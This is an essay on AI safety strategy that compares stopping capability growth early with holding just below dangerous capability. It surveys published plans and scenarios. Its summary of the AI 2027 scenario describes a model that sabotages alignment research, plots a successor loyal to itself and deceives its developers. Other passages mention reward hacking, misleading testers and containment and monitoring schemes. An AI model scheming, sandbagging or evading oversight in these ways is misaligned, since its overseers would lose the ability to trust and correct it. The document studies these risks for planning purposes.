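# Where an AI Project Without Rivals Should Spend Extra Time: Stopping Early or Holding Just Below Dangerous Capability

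## The decision and the background it needs

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI systems, and each new generation can do more than the one before. Many researchers expect some later generation to be capable of causing a catastrophe, either by acting against its operators or by giving a malicious user the means, but they disagree about how soon that generation will arrive. One response is to slow down and use the time to make the systems safer. The usual objection is that competitors would not slow down too. A developer without competitors would not face that objection, but it would still have to decide how capable its systems should be when it spends the extra time.

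A race-free project is a developer that does not expect a rival to overtake it if it slows, either because it has no rivals or because its rivals have signed an enforced agreement. It still cannot wait forever, because a treaty can collapse or a government can lose patience. Its time budget is the number of years it can delay before something outside the project takes away that option.

The capability curve is the path of AI systems' general ability over time, from today's systems to ones far beyond humans. In the third essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a developer's place on this curve with two quantities. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or used. The safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build and use safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside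 the range.

The dangerous part of the curve starts where the safety range ends. For a given ability, such as breaking into computer networks, the dangerous-capability threshold is the level above which a system could cause a catastrophe that the safeguards in place would not prevent. Stronger safeguards raise the threshold, so a system that is above it in a careless laboratory can be below it in a careful one.

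Estimates of when the danger begins differ by years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports warnings from the autumn of 2026. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027, a feedback loop in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Mother Jones treats Christiano's date as an outlier even among people who fear such outcomes, most of whom think in terms of a few years. Their critics dispute the premises altogether. A critic who thinks AI development is safe by default might draw no upper limit to the safety range in Carlsmith's diagram.

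### Alignment research, and why help from AI changes the question

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, calls an AI system aligned when it behaves as intended. Developers train a system on examples and rewards rather than writing its goals into it directly, so what it learns can differ from what they wanted. It may find a way to collect the reward without doing the task ("reward hacking"), or mislead the people who test it. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that a project take it as a sign that alignment is hard if these problems persist, and as a sign that it is easier if fixes keep working as models grow.

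Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to tell whether they do. Carlsmith's broader notion of "safety progress" also includes limiting what a system could do if it went wrong and giving it incentives to cooperate. A developer may have to do this work before dangerous systems exist. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that losing control of systems more powerful than people would be irreversible, so developers may no longer be able to rely on trial and error once they have built such systems.

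When AI systems contributed nothing to this research, the capability level at which a developer paused made little difference to how much got done. Stronger models were more realistic subjects to study, but the same people would have worked at about the same pace either way, and pausing at a lower level was safer. The debate was mostly about whether to pause at all.

Systems that can do research themselves change this. Near-human AI, meaning systems that do much of a skilled researcher's work without surpassing the best human experts across the board, could run experiments around the clock in many copies. A year of working with them might yield several years' worth of results. The research speedup is the factor by which AI help multiplies the pace of alignment research. If it rises steeply with capability, a project with a fixed number of years has to consider at which capability levels to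 spend them. The systems that help most are also more dangerous to keep running.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some areas are covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. The slime is loss of control. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts it harmlessly, which is safety progress, and a weak flashlight, which is their ability to evaluate risk. They can also stand still until the lamp has melted the slime. Because AI can help with research, the lamp gets stronger as the explorers go deeper, but so does the poison. Carlsmith lists both a global halt and safe access to "automated alignment researchers" as intermediate goals a strategy might aim for, and they lie at quite different depths.

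There is some evidence that AI already speeds up AI research. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, though humans still direct the work.

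Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, asked for "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence", according to Mother Jones. The finding is also about making AI more capable, and alignment research may speed up by more or less than that work does. The value of pausing at a high level of capability depends on how much alignment research speeds up.

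### Two measures of capability

A project that wants to stop at a chosen capability level needs a way to tell what level it has reached. Two measures come up often.

METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability in human working time. METR records how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives AI systems the same tasks. The systems succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A four-hour horizon does not mean that the system works for four hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

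According to the table on Wikipedia, GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of about 4 minutes when it was released in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14 hours 30 minutes in February 2026. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 1 hour 3 minutes. In March, METR (2026) made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, which would put Opus 4.6's 50% horizon nearer 12 hours. In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, about the most that METR's tasks could then measure.

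*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's next round of results. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. It finds that some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The original chart showed horizons doubling every four months.

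Equal multiples on the time-horizon scale are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are a factor of ten. This means that the early part of the growth since GPT-4, up to 30 minutes, was easier to achieve than the rest.

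The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines scores from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, into one number. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve that converts an index value into an expected score, so models released years apart can be compared on one scale even after the older tests have become too easy. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

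The points are easier to interpret when converted into time. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month. By September 2026 the top score was 166. GPT-6 Astra held it, two points above Claude Fable 5.1 and four above GPT-5.6 Sol, Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. By November Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had moved to the top.

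Despite their high scores, these two models are not yet dependable colleagues. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI completes far shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark charts suggest. One reason he gives is that benchmarks favour tasks with a mechanical test of success. Much of alignment research lacks such a test, so the gap between benchmarks and real work matters more here than it would for ordinary programming.

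### Three ways to spend the same years

The index lets us compare the options, here with invented numbers. Suppose a project without rivals is at 166, the danger begins at 180, and the project can delay for three years. At 14 points a year, it would reach 180 after one year if it never slowed. With the delay, it would reach 180 after four years, whichever option it picks.

With an early stop, the project stops increasing general capability well before anyone thinks its systems are dangerous or able to do most research. For three years it trains no stronger general model, while its researchers analyze their existing models, build tools for interpreting the models' internals, and test training methods. The project then resumes at the normal pace and covers the remaining 14 points in a year.

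In a near-threshold hold, the project first spends about ten months raising capability to 178, just below the dangerous level. For the next three years it keeps general capability fixed while thousands of copies of its best system run alignment experiments in a closed data centre. People monitor the copies, check their results and study the system itself.

A rising ceiling is a cap on capability that the project lifts in planned steps. Here the cap might go up by 1.75 points every six months. Before each step, the staff would have to give a board a safety case, which is a structured argument that the next level is acceptably safe, and the board could refuse the increase. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes checkpoints and a board of this kind for a government-run project.

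| Option | Level at which the project spends the delay | Time spent between 173 and 180 |
|---|---|---|
| Early stop | 166 | 6 months |
| Near-threshold hold | 178 | 3 years 6 months |
| Rising ceiling | Evenly from 166 to 180 | 2 years |

The last column covers the upper half of the climb, where AI help is strongest and the systems are most dangerous. Someone who expects a large research speedup will want more time there, while someone who doubts that people can safely contain such systems will want less. The example is simplified, because nobody has established the ECI value at which the danger starts, and one number cannot track several dangerous abilities that advance at different rates. If AI keeps accelerating its own development, the unslowed climb would take less than the year assumed here, and a project that stopped early would have even less time in the upper half.

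### What counts as early in late 2026

A developer that stopped in March 2023 would have kept its systems at GPT-4's level, with a time horizon of four minutes and little to contribute to research. Developers can no longer stop at that level. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. TheZvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on the company's danger scale. A project could go back to older models, but the methods for building the newer ones would still be known.

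The earliest a project can now stop is therefore at about the present level. Whether that still counts as stopping early depends on which evidence one trusts. Hong's and Naam's evidence suggests that today's systems fall well short of a skilled researcher, so a stop now would come before AI does most of the work. If Christiano's view of the next six months is right, a stop now might already be a hold just below dangerous capability. Near the present level, the two options blend into each other, and uncertainty about where the danger starts makes it hard to tell which one a project has chosen.

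### The assumption about rivals

The question assumes an AI project without rivals, which is a strong assumption because no AI project today is free of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* describes Fable 5.2 overtaking Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on many benchmarks soon after the Gemini release. On 17 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had also passed Gemini 4 Carbon and was behind only Fable 5.2 on the firm's combined score. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

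An AI project would need a very large lead over its rivals to have much extra time. GPT-6 Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 in September amounts to about seven weeks at the usual 14 points a year. Two years of extra time would take a 28-point lead, nearly the gap between o1-mini and GPT-6 Astra. Rivals would also have to neither speed up nor steal the leader's models. Merging developers under one government would not be enough either. Hastings-Woodhouse, who studies that case for the United States, expects that such a project would probably aim to beat foreign adversaries to advanced AI.

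An enforced agreement is therefore the more plausible way to get years of extra time, but none exists. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not.

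## Where published plans and scenarios put the slowdown

Several researchers have written detailed forecasts of how an AI slowdown might go or recommendations for when developers should slow down. Hardly any of these accounts deal with a project that has no rivals. In most, the leading developer is only a few months ahead, and in a few, a treaty gives everyone a decade or more. The time available largely explains where the writers put the slowdown. Those who expect only a few months want to save them for systems that can do most of the research, while those who expect a decade can use some of it earlier.

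### Spending a lead of a few months

*Situational Awareness*, an essay that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, already included the idea of using a lead for safety. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years. He wanted the United States to be well ahead of China when they did, partly so that a developer with a comfortable lead could use some of it for extra alignment work while AI was improving AI. He did not set a capability level at which a developer should stop.

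Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, was more specific in *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025). He wrote the plan for an imaginary company, Magma, that takes the risks seriously and is at or near the front of the race. Magma makes its models more capable as fast as it can until they substantially speed up AI research, and then shifts its effort towards safety. Clymer gives three ways for this period to end. Magma may develop AI systems that it can trust to do safety research in place of its human staff, or it may help bring about a long pause that other developers join. If neither seems possible, it may give up its place at the frontier, which Clymer calls "self-destruction".

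### Slowing down after the danger has appeared

The best-known account of a slowdown is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario that follows an American company called OpenBrain month by month as it uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. The story splits into two endings in October 2027.

In September 2027 OpenBrain develops Agent-4. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, a level the authors call the "superhuman AI researcher". The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed. Its algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because the copies have to wait for experiments to run on limited computing power.

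Agent-4 has not taken on the goals OpenBrain tried to train into it. It plans to build a successor that serves it rather than the company, and it deliberately does poor work on the small part of alignment research that might expose it. Agent-3, an older model assigned to test it, finds that Agent-4 gets better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability for sabotage. Tools that scan the model's internal activity also detect a lot of "thinking" about deception and takeover in copies working on unrelated tasks. An employee leaks the evidence to the press, and a committee of executives and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while a Chinese rival is two months behind.

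In one ending the committee carries on, and in 2030 an AI system descended from Agent-4 kills nearly all humans. In the other, it votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so they have to write to one another in English, and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. The researchers question isolated copies, which give contradictory accounts of their work, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. By November it has trained a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is weaker, speeding up AI research 20 times compared with Agent-4's 70. It is still misaligned, but it cannot plot for long without someone noticing. Safer-2, in January 2028, is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. In February, Safer-3 surpasses the top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, and in April, Safer-4 is superintelligent.

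The slowdown is short. OpenBrain gets back to its October level in about three months and reaches superintelligence four months later than in the other ending, where it does so in December 2027. The slowdown also starts late, when Agent-4 is already working against its makers, so the company is above the dangerous-capability threshold and has to come back down. It never holds at a chosen level afterwards. In April 2028 some of its researchers beg for more time, but the Chinese company is close behind and OpenBrain goes ahead.

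One criticism of this ending is that humanity survives through a series of lucky breaks. The noise test exposes Agent-4. Someone leaks the memo. One different vote on the committee would have produced a tie. The isolated copies fail to agree on a story. Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read the internals of a neural network, and its methods are simple enough for people to follow. OpenBrain trains Safer-1 with Agent-4's help, and Agent-4 fails to corrupt it. The team then finds a training method that produces the right goals within about two months. If these seven events were independent and each had an 80% chance, all of them would happen about 21% of the time. They are not really independent, and some have substitutes (another test might have exposed Agent-4), so the figure only illustrates how a series of likely events can be unlikely as a whole.

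*AI 2027* contains a partial reply. The authors were aiming for predictive accuracy, and they wrote this branch by looking for the most likely way for humans to stay in control from that starting point, which may still be improbable. They do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, although they think slowing down was better than racing.

In a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo is incredulous that alignment could be solved that fast: "You think you can do all this in three months?" He expects it to take more than a year, and he expects developers to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, perhaps restarting some training runs with a different design. If he is right, the slowdown ending's timetable was much too short.

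### Four plans for four amounts of time

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much time they give the developer. Under Plan A, a strong international agreement provides about ten years. Under Plan B, the US government helps American developers get one to three years ahead of China. Under Plan C, one responsible company uses its own lead, a matter of months. Under Plan D, the leading company is unwilling to slow down, and a few concerned employees do what they can with almost no extra time. Which plan is available depends on political will, so a developer cannot just choose one. A project without rivals is in the position of Plan A.

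Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who also worked on the OpenBrain scenario, have since written a draft roadmap for Plan C, which *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises. They assume a company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and whose leaders will make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of a takeover.

The company prepares until AI systems speed up the labour in AI research about threefold. It then keeps making its systems more capable while it looks for ways to detect scheming and to get useful safety work out of them. It pauses at the minimum handoff level, or Min-H, the lowest general capability at which AI systems, if aligned, could take over developing their successors and keeping those successors safe. Greenblatt and Larsen choose this level because a later pause gets more research out of the same number of months. During the pause, the company improves the systems' alignment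 and their skill at safety work without raising their general capability.

The pause ends with the handoff, when people let the AI systems manage further development. The pause uses up most of the company's lead, but the AI systems will also need some of it to proceed safely. A company six months ahead would pause for somewhat less than six months.

Two of the roadmap's exceptions are relevant to a project with more time. The first is for a company with a large lead, which does not have to rush to Min-H. It can pause earlier and still have time for a second period of work at Min-H. The roadmap describes such a lead as unlikely under Plan C, but a project without rivals has one by definition. The second exception is for a company that cannot protect its models and algorithms from theft. If China's progress depends mostly on what it takes from American companies, those companies lose little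 by slowing down. They could go at whatever pace China would manage by itself, and they might never fully pause. Their capability ceiling would then rise with a rival's progress.

Greenblatt and Larsen call their text a very rough draft and write that the plan's most likely result is "arguably" a takeover by misaligned AI, because the company has so little time. They recommend the plan for someone with limited resources and expect real companies to act less sensibly. They guess that companies will run past Min-H without stopping and that control will slip to AI systems without anyone deciding that it should. They also discuss an option much like Clymer's third, in which the leading company stops, lets others overtake it and offers them its safety research. They consider this politically very unlikely, though they can imagine people later seeing it as the obviously right choice.

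### A decade under a treaty

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project followed its forecast with a recommendation, *AI 2040*. Its main scenario, Plan A, describes how the United States and China could agree to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The announcement calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to slow research, force AI companies to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries.

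An American president decides in 2028 or 2029 to seek a deal, and both countries declare where their AI chips are. The slowdown begins with a temporary halt to all new training while they negotiate and set up inspections.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which training resumes under a ceiling in the early 2030s. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek train models in data centres that both governments monitor. The governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount, and the resulting systems are available to everyone. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, contributed to the scenario but speaks only for himself.

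In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling. By then the systems have reached what the scenario calls "top-expert-dominating AI", which means they are at least as good as the best human experts, as well as cheaper and faster. This is a higher level than near-human AI. On the scenario's default path, without the agreement, it comes only two months before superintelligence.

Plan A thus combines an early stop, a rising ceiling and a hold. In Alexander's account, the level of the hold depends on what people can contain. The systems may not be fully aligned, so people keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Alexander believes this would work, with enough care, for systems at the level of top human experts, but he does not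 believe it would work for a superintelligence.

As 80,000 Hours describes it, the developers first use the time to build control measures, which adversarial teams keep testing. They then improve the systems' training until the systems are honest and cooperative, though perhaps not in every situation. After that they put huge numbers of copies to work on alignment, aiming to develop AI that people can understand thoroughly or even prove safe. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could do this alone in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed would need only a few years. Meanwhile, the economy would grow faster than it ever has.

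The length of the hold is less definite than the name *AI 2040* suggests. Alexander writes of spending about ten years at the top-expert level, but in the scenario only about five years pass between the mid-2030s and 2040. The pause can continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment, but *AI 2040* does not plan for much longer than a decade or two, partly because treaties tend to collapse and partly because either country could be training a dangerous system on hidden chips. The hold ends when the AI systems are judged fully aligned. Governments then give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and in the scenario they develop superintelligence soon afterwards.

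The AI Futures Project considers Plan A unlikely and unsafe. 80,000 Hours reports that the authors see a 5 to 20% chance of Plan A or something like it happening. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these estimates give a 4 to 17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends the plan because he thinks every alternative is worse.

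Plan A is also a best case in that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries behave as they realistically would. A treaty removes the race, but no single project is in charge. Kokotajlo considers it dangerous for one company or government to control the most capable systems, so he wants several companies in several countries to reach each level together. A single project without rivals could follow the same sequence of levels, but its leaders would still pose the danger he wants to avoid.

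### Stopping first and planning later

The scenario also sketches some alternatives in less detail. In Plan S (for "shut down"), the world stops making frontier AI more capable but keeps the systems it already has. In the preferred version, countries take several years to agree on a safe way forward and then resume development. This is an early stop, at whatever level the best systems have reached when the deal takes effect.

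The authors would prefer Plan S if the agreement were stable and more capable AI would either not help safety research much or be too dangerous to use. They would prefer Plan A if the agreement might not last and more capable systems would be both helpful and safe. They tentatively lean towards Plan A because they fear that even a well-run shutdown could collapse within about a decade and lead to another race. In the discussion below the AI Futures Project announcement, one of them replied that Plan S is a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

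Another participant in this discussion proposed using the extra years to enhance human intelligence, so that wiser people could decide what to do about AI. The author answered that greatly raising the intelligence of the whole population was almost impossible within 30 years. Someone else proposed a "Plan A*", in which governments heavily restrict the supply of AI chips but let research on algorithms continue, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years. Under this plan, capability would keep rising slowly during the delay rather than stop.

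Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, recommend stopping early. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in capability while letting people keep using today's safe applications. The halt would have no set end date and would last until development can continue without catastrophic risks.

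Progress could also stop without anyone choosing it. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios to help policymakers prepare for different outcomes. In the Plateau scenario, AI fails to transform the economy as quickly as investors had hoped, and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. A developer in this situation would have extra time but would not have chosen the capability level at which that time came.

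### The plans compared

| Plan | Forecast or recommendation | Level at which slowing starts | Duration | Use of the time | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Recommendation | No fixed level; while AI automates AI research | Part of a lead | Extra alignment work | The lead runs out |
| Clymer, 2025 | Recommendation | AI substantially speeds up AI research | Depends on the lead | Safety work | Trusted AI researchers, a joint pause, or leaving the frontier |
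| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Forecast, one of two endings | Superhuman AI researcher, after signs of sabotage | About 3 months to regain that level | Training a system with readable reasoning | Apparent success, with a rival close behind |
| Greenblatt's Plans A to D, 2025 | Recommendations for different situations | Varies with the situation | 10 years, 1–3 years, months, almost none | Safety work | The time runs out or AI takes over the work |
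| Roadmap for Plan C | Recommendation | Min-H | Most of a lead of 1–12 months | Alignment and skill at safety research | Handoff |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Recommendation | Current level, then a rising ceiling, then a hold at top-expert level | Until 2040, or longer if needed | Control, then alignment research by AI | A judgement that the systems are aligned |
| *AI 2040*, Plan S | Alternative that the authors take seriously | Frontier at the time of the deal | Several years or more | Agreeing on a safe way forward | A planned restart, or collapse of the deal |
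| Scher and colleagues | Recommendation | About the present level | No fixed date | Using existing AI while the danger remains | Development can go on without catastrophic risks |
| CFG, Plateau | One of five possible futures | Wherever the funding dries up | Not planned | No safety plan | Not planned |

The writer of a scenario decides both where a developer stops and whether stopping there works, so a hold that succeeds in the story is no evidence that a real one would. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, makes a broader complaint in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, dismissing all of AI 2027 as "a work of fiction" that governments took too seriously. The AI 2027 team has said that 2027 was only the single most likely year in their forecast and that their median dates were somewhat later.

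Marcus's criticism is fair about the dates, and the later scenario's dates are no firmer. Alexander admits superintelligence follows so soon after the handover in 2040 for the sake of the story, and he would let the AI systems wait until 2100 if they needed to. He also says the team would recommend a different pace if circumstances in the 2030s required it.

A detailed scenario is more useful for showing what has to be true for a stopping level to make sense. The hold in Plan A works only if people can contain systems as good as the best human experts and the treaty lasts long enough for those systems to do their research. The pause in the Plan C roadmap makes sense only if AI becomes much more useful for safety research close to Min-H. The slowdown ending depends on people catching a scheming system that is better at AI research than they are.

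The plans are not independent of one another. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six authors for the 2026 scenario. Four of them (Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Romeo Dean) also wrote the 2025 one, and a fifth is Greenblatt. Several of these plans put the crucial months at about the point where AI can do the work of the best researchers, and their agreement largely reflects the views of one small group.

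Greenblatt and Larsen co-wrote plans for both a short time budget and a long one. In Plan C, the company has only a few months to spend. They considered having it pause at the point where it might lose control of anything smarter, but decided it should probably accept some risk of losing control early on so that it has more time at Min-H. Plan A gives the world a decade. Countries hold at a level where they can still contain the systems, and they keep their safeguards in place for years before they trust AI with more. Greenblatt and Larsen treat having more time as a reason to take less risk on the way to the hold.

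## What speaks for stopping early

The best-known advocates of an early stop are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that anyone who builds superintelligence with today's methods will lose control of it and that everyone will die as a result. They want a worldwide ban on frontier AI development. Someone who thinks the danger is much lower can still accept several of their reasons for stopping early.

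### Nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject waiting for clearer signs of danger. They write that nobody knows where the critical thresholds are, and that AI systems could automate AI research inside a laboratory without any earlier accident to alert the public.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* defines a threshold as a point where slightly more of the same thing has a very different result. One example is nuclear fission. The reaction in a lump of uranium dies out if each neutron leads on average to slightly less than one new neutron, and runs away if it leads to slightly more than one. Adding a little uranium can turn the first case into the second. The other example is the human brain, which has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's and is three or four times as large. Our ancestors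 became able to build a civilisation somewhere in that range, and nobody could have found the point by comparing brains. AI models grow by larger factors. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns, and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

If they are right, a project that tries to hold just below the dangerous level cannot tell where that level is. In the earlier example, the project believes that the danger begins at 180 on Epoch's index, so it holds at 178. If the danger really begins at 175, the project spends three years above it. A project that stopped at 166 would still be nine points below it.

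Scher and colleagues point to dangers other than loss of control. Rapid automation could destabilise economies, and AI that undermines military deterrence could give a country a reason to strike first. These dangers could begin at a lower level of capability than loss of control.

However, stopping early protects a project only until it resumes. If it still plans to build superintelligence, it will then have to cross the same unknown threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that the threshold may be far off, perhaps a new architecture and a decade of research away, in which case the project would have spent its extra years far from any danger.

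Advocates of stopping early can reply that holding too high is the worse mistake, because the project would run thousands of copies of a dangerous system for years, while stopping too low would only lose it some help with its research. This is a good argument for leaving a margin below the estimated threshold. It supports stopping at today's level only if the estimate is so poor that no smaller margin would be enough.

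### Doing without AI helpers

Plans to hold just below dangerous capability rely on AI to do much of the alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares object in *Why would making humans smarter help?* that an AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would be smart enough to be dangerous. Developers also have no known solutions for training an AI specifically on alignment, and no way to check whether its proposals are safe. Flawed work could therefore go unnoticed, whether a misaligned system produced it deliberately or an honest one made a mistake.

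More generally, Michael Dickens argues in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* that when companies plan to have slightly superhuman AI align its successors, they admit that they cannot solve alignment themselves. He adds that they do not know how hard the problem is and are relying on a technique nobody has used.

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Plan C roadmap, disagrees. He thinks developers can get useful work out of systems they know to be misaligned, as long as they keep those systems under control. He also thinks people, with help from weaker AI, would only need to make sure the first systems capable of a handoff are trustworthy, which is a more modest aim than solving alignment once and for all.

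His critics doubt that there is a level at which AI can make real progress on alignment but can neither defeat humanity nor design a successor that could. Even if there is one, they say, it would be a small target that current methods could not reliably hit, and companies would go past it. The last worry applies mostly to companies in a race. A project without rivals could stop, so it would only need to know that such a level exists and roughly where it is.

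If the project stopped early, in late 2026, its researchers would presumably keep using the AI systems they already had. These would be weaker helpers than later ones, but the researchers would have a better chance of checking the systems' work.

### A global ban and smarter researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect today's scientists to solve alignment even during a ban. They think the problem is solvable, but that people are not yet at the level where feeling sure of a solution is good evidence of having one. They compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who often believed they were close to making gold.

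Yudkowsky and Soares's preferred way out is to make some people smarter. They hope biotechnology can produce researchers a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann. Such researchers might notice when they were rationalising and stop expecting ideas to work when they would not. They would also have ordinary human emotions and motives, so they would be much easier to trust than an AI. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a group like this might try to seize power, but they think this risk is manageable if its members are visibly altruistic, the enhancement is gradual and the institution is well designed. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, they say that enhanced people could not compete with a superintelligence.

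The ban would have to last while all this happened. Yudkowsky and Soares propose limits on how many advanced AI chips anyone can own, and If Anyone Builds It, the book's website, also lists a ban on AI research, because further breakthroughs could make superintelligence impossible to prevent. Governments would monitor compliance and, as a last resort, use military force against a country that went ahead anyway. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that leaders who understood the danger would have no reason to cheat, because cheating would risk their own lives. They cite arms-control treaties and the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as precedents. More than eighty years have passed since the first atomic bomb, and they think a delay of that length might well be enough.

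*Can a monitoring regime last forever?* argues against a permanent ban because researchers would probably find far more efficient ways to build AI eventually, or somebody would get around the ban. It also argues that humanity's descendants should be free to become what they wish.

The main difficulty with the plan is how long it takes. One researcher who is founding an organisation for adult cognitive enhancement thinks editing adults' genes for intelligence would need big breakthroughs. He expects genetic engineering of embryos to work within a couple of decades. The children would then need twenty years or more to grow up and train, so the first team might be about forty years away. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves want many enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on the problem, and they say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work.

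They reply that enhancement is only one of several paths worth exploring, and that people who dislike it can still support the ban. That is a reasonable political argument, but it does not help a project with three years to spend, which needs work that ordinary researchers can finish in that time.

### Theory has hardly been tried

One candidate is theoretical alignment, which uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what it would take for a system to have the goals its makers intended. Some advocates of a pause say that very little effort has gone into this compared with making AI more capable. Theorists can also make progress without stronger models.

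In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that the field had already been through something like an early stop. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to study, so they developed theories and ran toy experiments, which in her view achieved very little. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute had since said that its own efforts failed. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had worked on "assistance games", in which a machine is uncertain what a person wants and learns it by helping them, but this work seemed to her mostly irrelevant to modern AI. She expected a pause to bring another "winter", in which false but plausible ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

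Her critics replied that if alignment is as hard as the theorists believed, a small group was likely to fail at it, so their failure is weak evidence about whether the approach can work. They also doubted the progress she contrasted with that failure, because training a model on human feedback makes it behave more pleasantly but may only teach it to play a nicer character.

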